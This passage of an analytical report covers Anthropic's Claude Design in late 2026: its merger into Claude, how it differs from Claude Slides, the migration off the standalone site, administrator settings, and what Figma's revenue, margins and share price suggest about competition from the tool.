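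Vonk, who had published a table comparing Claude's tools six weeks earlier, objected that the merger only moves the choice of tool from the user to the model. Claude can guess wrong, so somebody who wanted two paragraphs about a sale might get a designed one-pager, or the reverse. The objection is weaker for Claude Design than for Cowork, because the message box has an Output menu where users can pick Design. By default, Claude also asks before it takes an action.

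The other worry is cost, because an agent that plans its work and uses software tools needs far more tokens than a chatbot that simply replies. Nolan pointed out that the merged product might treat easy questions as agent work, and cited a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study in which agents' coding tasks used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat tasks. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of an easy question in the merged product, since an agent converting 30 euros into dollars has almost nothing to plan. Nolan was writing on launch day, before anybody could have measured the effect.

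Claude Design draws on the same allowance as the rest of Claude, so even a modest increase in what routine questions use would leave designers with less for prototypes.

### Slides or Design

In April, people made slide decks in Claude Design, but they now make them in Claude Slides, which has its own setting for administrators. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* assigns visuals, mock-ups, prototypes, one-pagers and landing pages to Claude Design.

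| | Claude Slides | Claude Design |
|---|---|---|
| Made for | Presentations | Screens, prototypes and single pages |
| Arrangement | Slides in a fixed order, with thumbnails | Artboards on an open canvas |
| Typical use | Present it from Claude | Click through it, or hand it to engineers |
| Exports | PowerPoint, PDF, Google Slides | The same three, plus web page, .zip file, other companies' tools and Claude Code |

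Slides differs from Design mainly because a deck has an order. In Slides, the user can move a slide earlier, skip it during a talk, or press a key to jump to slide 7. Those controls would make little sense for a landing page. The product manager at the tennis company would use Design for her sign-up flow and Slides for the five slides to persuade her director. She can request both in one conversation, and both can use the company's design system, so the green should match.

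The two tools still overlap. Design can export to PowerPoint, so a user can make a few slide-shaped artboards and turn them into a deck, but without the controls for presenting it.

Both tools now make artifacts. Claude has made them since 2024, but Anthropic now calls those made in a chat before 16 September "legacy" artifacts. They still work, but nobody can make more of them. On paid plans, the new kind can save up to 100 MB of data between visits and connect to apps such as Google Calendar. If designs can also save data this way, the tennis prototype could save a tester's bookings without an engineer setting up a database.

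### Out of beta and on every plan

Docs, Slides and Design left beta on 8 October, when Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) announced that they were available on every plan, including Free. In April, only paying subscribers could use Claude Design.

The sources differ on when Free users got access. The 16 September entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) includes the Free plan, but the table Vonk published on 25 September limits Claude Design to paid plans. The October announcement presents free access as new, so Anthropic probably revised the September entry later.

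Anthropic also announced that people had made more than 45 million docs, decks and designs since the September launch, or about two million a day over 22 days. It didn't publish a separate figure for designs, which may be a small share because most office workers need written documents far more often than prototypes. The total doesn't separate finished work from discarded drafts. It also doesn't show whether Claude Design had grown since April, when Anthropic counted people instead of items.

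For large companies, Anthropic added support for encryption keys that the customer controls. On 15 October, it turned the three products on by default for most Enterprise customers. The beta had ended by early December, but Anthropic still warned in its guide that comments sometimes vanish before Claude reads them and that two people editing a design at once may have problems.

The October announcement introduced two more tools in beta. Claude Motion, for Team and Enterprise customers, writes code that animates text, charts and pictures into a short explainer, which the user can download as a video. Claude Dashboards, for all paid plans, answers questions about a company's data with charts that stay up to date and show the query behind each number.

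### Which model makes the designs

Claude Design started on Opus 4.7. According to the release notes, Anthropic followed that model with Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It also released Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper model, on 28 September and the small Haiku 5.5 on 7 October.

Anthropic hasn't named the model that now runs Claude Design, and neither its guide nor its product page mentions one. Claude Design most likely uses whichever model the user has chosen for the conversation, since it now works inside ordinary conversations and users could already choose between models in April. Enterprise administrators can limit which models their staff use, and that limit presumably applies to designs too.

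If so, two people with the same prompt and the same design system could get noticeably different results. Opus 5.5 came first in November's blind comparison by professional designers, which is a good reason to choose it for important work. A cheaper model may be enough for a wireframe.

### The closing of the old site

Anthropic plans to close the separate site on 14 December 2026. According to Anthropic's *Move from standalone Claude Design to Claude*, the site will then be read-only, and nobody will be able to start a project there.

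Anthropic changed the terms during the autumn. html.to.design's *How to export Claude Design projects to Figma before the migration deadline* reports that in October the migration didn't yet include projects. Anthropic said that details on moving them were coming but gave no date. It planned to delete the original projects after the deadline, along with their chats and comments, and public links to them would stop working. The company behind the article makes a plugin that copies projects into Figma, so it had a reason to stress the risk of losing them, but it was citing Anthropic's own help page. By 6 November, the help page included an option to move projects as well. Anthropic was still rolling that option out to paid plans in early December, less than two weeks before the deadline.

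| Work on the old site | Does it move to Claude? | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Yes, once the option reaches the user's paid plan | Stays usable until 14 December |
| Design systems | Yes | Becomes read-only after a move, once the new option for moving projects arrives |
| Empty design systems, and those made from a built-in theme | No | Stays on the old site |
| Chats and comments | No | Stays until the site closes |

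Losing the chats may do more harm than it seems, because a project that moves without its chat keeps every colour and measurement but loses the reasons for them. Any explanation that an engineer might need is worth copying before 14 December.

Downloading a project is also a sensible precaution for anyone still waiting for the option to move it. According to html.to.design, Anthropic offered no bulk download in October, so users had to download projects one at a time.

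Design systems could be moved separately before the option to move projects arrived. Anyone who can use Claude Design can start the move, which transfers every eligible design system in the organisation, including other people's. Each system keeps its owner, but published ones appear in all colleagues' menus unless somebody has marked them private. A company quietly preparing a new brand should check that its design system is marked private before anyone starts the move.

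Moving also makes a design system harder to edit for a while. The old copy becomes read-only, and Anthropic doesn't yet let people edit the new copy by hand, so they have to ask Claude for each change. Any edits they made to the old copy after moving it don't carry over. Anthropic says on its product page that moved systems "aren't perfect" and offers a button that has Claude tidy the guide, design tokens and components. Designers can compare the result with the original while the old site is still open.

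Some design systems will fail to move, for example because they are too large. Their editors will have to repair them on the old site and try again, presumably before 14 December, when that site becomes read-only.

### What administrators have to do

Administrators need to check that both artifacts and design systems are on in their organisation's settings. The old site and the new version have separate switches, so a company that enabled Claude Design in spring may not have enabled the new version. Enterprise customers are the most likely to miss a setting, because Claude Design is now on by default for most of them while design systems are off. Their staff can make designs straight away, but the designs won't follow the company's style. Anthropic also asks owners to choose a default design system for new work.

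Another risk is automatic deletion. Anthropic warns that if a company's retention period covers artifacts, Claude can permanently delete a moved project or design system that nobody opens during that period. With a 90-day limit, a project moved on 1 December and not opened since could be gone by early March. An administrator who moves hundreds of old projects to keep them safe could lose many this way, so the company should download the important ones or change the retention period first.

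Organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't keep their data, may not be able to move. According to html.to.design, they couldn't turn on artifacts in October, and Anthropic told them to download their projects before the site closed. But the product page in early December listed only some kinds of artifact as unavailable to them, with the rest off by default. Downloading is the safer choice until an administrator has confirmed that designs are among the available kinds.

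## How Figma, Adobe, Wix and Canva fared after the launch

Investors sold shares in design companies in April because they feared that Claude would take the companies' customers. Figma is the best test of that fear, because it competes most directly with Claude Design and reports its sales quarterly. Canva is private, and Adobe and Wix sell so many other things that a loss to Claude Design might not show in their total sales.

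### Figma's sales

Figma's revenue grew by more than 40% in each of the first three quarters of 2026.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Added since the previous quarter | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $333.4 million | 46% | $29.6 million | Ended before the launch |
| April to June | $370.1 million | 48% | $36.7 million | Launch on the 17th day |
| July to September | $391.4 million | 43% | $21.3 million | First full quarter after the launch |
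| October to December (forecast) | about $404 million | about 33% | about $13 million | |

The first two revenue figures come from Figma's own results, which Quartz (2026) reported in May and Figma (2026) announced in August. The third comes from Williams's *Figma (NYSE:FIG) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.32 EPS* (2026). The third quarter's growth rate and the 33% forecast come from EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026). Applying that 33% to revenue of $303.8 million in the last quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) gives about $404 million.

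Figma's first-quarter results can't show any effect of Claude Design, because the quarter ended 17 days before the launch. But Figma published them on 14 May, after the launch, which made them easy to read as a reply to Anthropic. The forecast that Figma raised the same day is slightly better evidence, because its managers had by then seen four weeks of sales with Claude Design on the market. They expected revenue of $1.422 billion to $1.428 billion for the year, $55 million more than before. In August they raised that to between $1.463 billion and $1.467 billion, and the November forecast implies about $1.5 billion.

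Figma also reports its net dollar retention rate for customers that spend more than $10,000 a year. The rate compares what these customers pay now with what they paid a year earlier. A rate of 136% means that for every $100 they paid a year ago, they now pay $136, even after some of them cut back or left.

That rate was 139% at the end of March, the highest in over two years according to Figma's *Prepared Remarks* (2026), and fell to 136% at the end of June. Growth in the number of customers above $10,000 also fell, from 37% to 34%. Claude Design may have contributed, but both figures would probably have fallen a little anyway, because Figma's March 2025 changes to its prices and plans were dropping out of the yearly comparison by the second quarter of 2026.

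The slowdown since the summer is larger. Figma does tend to forecast cautiously. It predicted 40% growth for the second quarter and got 48%, then predicted 36% for the third and got 43%. If it beats its fourth-quarter forecast by as much, growth will be about 40%, still well below the spring's rate. Fourth-quarter growth is also measured against a higher base, since Figma's sales had already grown 40% in the last quarter of 2025. The company has also been giving away more of its AI features.

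### What Figma's executives said about Claude Design

Dylan Field, Figma's chief executive, was angry with Anthropic at first. On the Monday after the launch, a Figma director asked him at a private event about his relationship with Anthropic. Upstarts Media reports that he praised Mike Krieger, who had just left Figma's board, but said of Anthropic, "They were not consistently candid in their communications." OpenAI's board had used almost the same words when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

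By May Figma's executives were more measured. Praveer Melwani, the finance chief, told Reuters that "you can't dismiss them", citing Anthropic's ability to train its own models and build products around them, as Kachwala reported. Figma pays other companies for access to most of the models it uses, so it pays a supplier's price for AI work that Anthropic can do at cost.

Field repeated the point to analysts the same day, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's transcript, *Figma, Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said that Google's rival tool, Stitch, had not had a substantial effect as far as he could tell, but he didn't say the same of Anthropic's tool. When an analyst asked whether anything so far in the second quarter suggested a change in competition, Field replied that the call was about the first quarter, and Melwani added that he was confident in the forecast.

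In August another analyst asked why Figma was doing well in such a crowded market and named Claude Design among its rivals. Field answered that teams try many AI tools and then return to Figma, because building software at scale is different from generating code or making "bathroom signs or greeting cards". S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Figma, Inc. FQ2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) also records him describing Figma as a product for professional designers, although many of its users aren't designers.

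Field's main argument is that demand for design will rise as code gets cheaper. "When code is a commodity, design is the competitive edge," he said in May. If apps cost less to write, companies will make more of them, customers will have more to choose from, and a well-designed app will stand out.

Field's argument is a good reason to expect more demand for people with design judgement, but it doesn't follow that they will pay for Figma, because Claude Design makes design cheaper too. A tennis club that can get a booking app built in an afternoon may care more about how the app looks and works, and may even hire a designer, but the designer could do the work in Claude.

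### How AI credits raise revenue and lower margins

Figma charges for AI features through prepaid credits, and each paid seat includes some. On 18 March Figma began enforcing the credit limits, so a team that runs out must now buy an add-on subscription or pay for what it uses.

Many customers accepted this. In April, over 75% of the business users who had previously exceeded their limits kept using credits. Quartz reported that these users kept buying credits, but Figma's figure only shows that they kept using them, and some may have stayed within the free allowance.

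Credits are less profitable than seats because someone has to run the AI model. Once Figma has written its ordinary software, another hour of use costs it very little. Every AI request, by contrast, uses computing that Figma has to pay for. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for seats that cost Figma $10 to provide. Gross profit, the revenue left after the direct cost of the service, is $90, and the gross margin is 90%. The customer then buys $40 of credits, and the AI work costs Figma $20:

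| | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats only | $100 | $10 | $90 | 90% |
| Seats and paid AI | $140 | $30 | $110 | 79% |
| Seats and free AI | $100 | $30 | $70 | 70% |

Figma earns more from this customer than before, but at a lower margin. The last row shows the result when Figma provides the same AI work for free, as it does with products still in beta.

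Figma's actual figures follow this pattern. In the second quarter, its gross profit rose 40% to $314 million, while revenue rose 48%. Those growth rates imply gross profit of about $224 million on revenue of $250 million a year earlier, so its gross margin fell from 90% to 85%. Of the additional $120 million in revenue, Figma kept about $90 million as gross profit, or roughly 75 cents per dollar. These figures exclude the shares Figma gives its staff as pay. In the first quarter, the company lost $142.4 million after counting $169 million of this pay.

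The margin was lower still in the first quarter, at 82%, because Figma enforced its credit limits only in the last two weeks. The first full quarter of charging added 2.5 percentage points. Melwani warned that the margin would keep fluctuating because Figma's new design agent and several other products were in free beta. By the end of July, more than half of the customers spending over $10,000 a year were using the agent every week, and Figma was covering the full cost of that use.

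Figma can cut the cost by sending easy requests to cheaper models and by using its own, which it has begun training. The share of work done by Figma's own models doubled in the third quarter. Using them also makes Figma less dependent on suppliers that compete with it.

But Figma has chosen growth over margins for now. Asked in October whether gross margins would return to the low 90s, Melwani answered "I don't know" and said it wasn't his main concern. He was willing to accept lower margins to reach a much larger market and expected to be able to raise prices later, according to KSL's *Figma CFO says design platform willing to put margins on the line*. In November Figma gave customers more credits for the same price, which Melwani said might reduce revenue in the short term.

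Claude Design may be costing Figma money without taking any of its customers. If Figma has to offer more AI for the same price because Anthropic includes a design tool in its subscriptions, this will hurt Figma's margins and prices first. Melwani said the spending would help Figma compete with tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, though he might have spent the money anyway.

### Figma's shares from May to December

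The Next Web (2026) reports that by May, Figma's shares were trading near their low of $16.60, down from $18.90 at the close on launch day. Invezz's *Figma stock jumps after AI-powered growth lifts annual revenue forecast* (2026) reported on 15 May that the shares jumped after the first-quarter results. Revenue beat analysts' expectations by $20 million, or about 6%.

Figma's next two sets of results also beat expectations, but its shares fell both times. On 5 August they dropped about 10% after the market closed. 中财网's *Figma受益AI需求强劲 上调全年营收预期至39%增长* (2026), a Chinese financial report, attributes the drop to margins, because Figma had raised its revenue forecast by $40 million without raising its profit forecast. The wider market explains little of this fall, since it came within hours of the results and outside normal trading.

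Figma's shares fell 7% in late trading after its third-quarter results on 4 November. BFM Bourse's *Figma sacrifie ses revenus pour conquérir l'IA, Wall Street sanctionne* attributes the fall to Figma's decision to give up revenue to spread its AI tools. The next afternoon the shares were at $18.73, down 10.4%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026).

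24/7 Wall St. measures the second figure from $20.90, which it labels the opening price. If the label is right, the fall from the previous day's close was bigger, because the shares had already fallen overnight. The market may also have been falling, as an undated ticker on the same page shows the S&P 500 down 3.91%. If the ticker refers to 5 November, a share with a beta of 1.5 should have lost about 5.9% with the market, which would leave an abnormal return of only −4.5%. The 7% fall in late trading is the better measure of what investors thought of the results.

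Before that fall, Figma's shares were down about 41% for the year, while the S&P 500 was up 12%. Almost all of the year's decline came before Claude Design launched. Figma closed at $20.32 the day before the launch, so at $20.90 the shares had recovered everything they lost that April day.

Figma's shares have fallen again since. *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI* (Jadeja, 2026) described them in late November as sliding towards their lowest price in a year despite the higher forecast. According to Earnings Feed's *FIG*, they closed at $17.70 on 4 December, 13% below the last close before the launch and 6% below the close on launch day.

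Investors therefore value the company less, even though its sales have grown faster than they expected. They may doubt that the growth will last or expect it to be less profitable. The timing of the last two falls suggests that profit is the bigger worry, but the two worries overlap, because a company that fears losing customers can't easily raise its prices.

### Adobe and Wix

If Adobe loses customers to Claude Design, it will probably lose Adobe Express users first. Adobe has added its Firefly models to Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere to help designers who already use those programs, according to PYMNTS's *After Claude Design Launched, Figma Raised Its Full-Year Outlook*.

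Adobe has also been pursuing Figma's customers. In September it was inviting users of Figma and similar products to test Project Oasis, a web-based graphic design tool with AI that takes a company's brand into account, according to Insider Monkey's *Adobe Is Inviting Figma Users to Test a New AI Design Tool*. If Figma starts to lose customers, they won't necessarily go to Anthropic.

Most of the April fall in Wix's share price came before the first report of Claude Design. Wix's revenue is also hard to interpret because the company owns the app builder Base44. If customers leave Wix's page editor for AI tools and some choose Base44, Wix could report rising sales while its original business shrinks. Figures for new subscribers to the editor alone would be more useful.

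### Why other design companies connect to Claude

Adobe, Canva and Wix let people send designs from Claude to their products, even though Claude Design competes with each of them to some extent. They face a choice that The Information's *Why Salesforce and Figma Are Placing Opposing Bets on the Future* describes for business software in general. Salesforce seems comfortable with people using its products through a chatbot such as Claude without opening them, while Figma wants people to keep working in Figma.

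Of the four companies, Canva's position is closest to Salesforce's. It worked inside Claude before the launch and endorsed Claude Design on the first day. Some of the drafts it gets in return probably come from people who would never have started in Canva and may eventually pay for it. Refusing to cooperate would have gained Canva little, since Claude could export to PowerPoint anyway.

Canva is vulnerable because it depends on people needing another tool to finish Claude's drafts. Anthropic reduced that need when it improved manual editing in June and added separate presentation software in September. Anthropic also controls the menu, so it decides how prominently Canva appears and which competitors appear beside it, as Adobe and Gamma have since June.

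Adobe has less to lose, because it still has Photoshop and Acrobat if the partnership goes badly. The connector sends users to Express, which competes with Canva for office workers and small businesses, and leaving those users to Canva would have been awkward.

Wix is taking a bigger risk. Through its connector, it can earn money by running the back end of sites designed in Claude. A shop still needs to store its orders, and customers rarely like moving that kind of data to another company. But Wix gives up the page editor, the part of its business that customers know best. If it only stores the data, Wix may find it harder to justify its price, particularly if Claude can connect the same page to a cheaper supplier.

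Figma lets developers bring in work from coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That work ends up on Figma's canvas, where Figma can charge for seats and credits. Use of this route grew 75% in the second quarter. Figma's server also lets coding agents take designs out, and Field told analysts that customers were moving work in both directions.

### Is displacement only delayed?

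Figma's results don't rule out that investors were right in April but early. Companies often buy software on annual contracts, and a customer that signed in March 2026 may be unable to cancel until March 2027. If renewals fall evenly through the year, only about 45% of the annual contracts running on launch day had come up for renewal by the end of September. The first of those customers had to decide whether to renew when Claude Design was a few weeks old and still a research preview.

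Staff can also stop using a product long before their employer stops paying for it. In February, more than two months before the launch, the trading firm Jane Street published an employee's post titled *I design with Claude more than Figma now*. One enthusiast at a highly technical company isn't typical, but a company full of such people would look like a loyal customer in Figma's accounts until someone checked whether its paid seats were being used.

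Figma's retention rate also doesn't capture the loss of people who never become customers, because it covers only existing customers paying more than $10,000 a year. A founder who is happy with the first prototype she makes in Claude may never sign up for Figma. That would reduce the count of new customers, which makes that count more revealing than the retention rate. Figma had about 690,000 paying customers at the end of March, 54% more than a year earlier, but that was before the launch. When an analyst asked in August about winning new customers, Melwani referred to growth that Figma had reported in earlier quarters.

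In *What does Figma do next?*, Cannon (2026) compares Figma with Sketch, the leading interface design program before it. Sketch had loyal users, plug-ins and the trust of large companies. Figma overtook it by letting whole teams design together in a browser, although Sketch's drawing tools still worked well. Cannon doesn't think Figma is finished, but worries that it is still solving the problem of working together on a canvas when the problem may have changed. Good results would not protect Figma from such a change, since Sketch presumably had them too.

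There is also a good case that AI is increasing demand for design software from all vendors. PYMNTS argues that Figma's customers had a ready alternative and didn't leave, but it relies on first-quarter results, from before the alternative was on sale. The second-quarter results are better evidence. About two-thirds of customers spending more than $10,000 a year added full seats at renewal, the same proportion as before, and Figma still kept more than 90% of its existing business, excluding growth. At one of the world's largest technology companies, more engineers than designers now have paid Figma seats. AI may be bringing people into design work who previously had no reason to use Figma.

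Figma also reported in May that large customers using its server for AI agents had added full seats about 70% faster than those that weren't. Companies that are growing quickly may be more likely to try both AI tools and Figma, so this difference doesn't prove that the two help each other.

Both sides can accept these numbers, because a company can grow quickly and still lose market share. If spending on design tools doubled in a year while Figma's revenue rose 43%, Figma's share of that spending would fall by more than a quarter. Nobody knows how fast Figma would have grown without Claude Design. Renewals will be a harder test, and every annual contract that was running on launch day will have come up for renewal by 17 April 2027.
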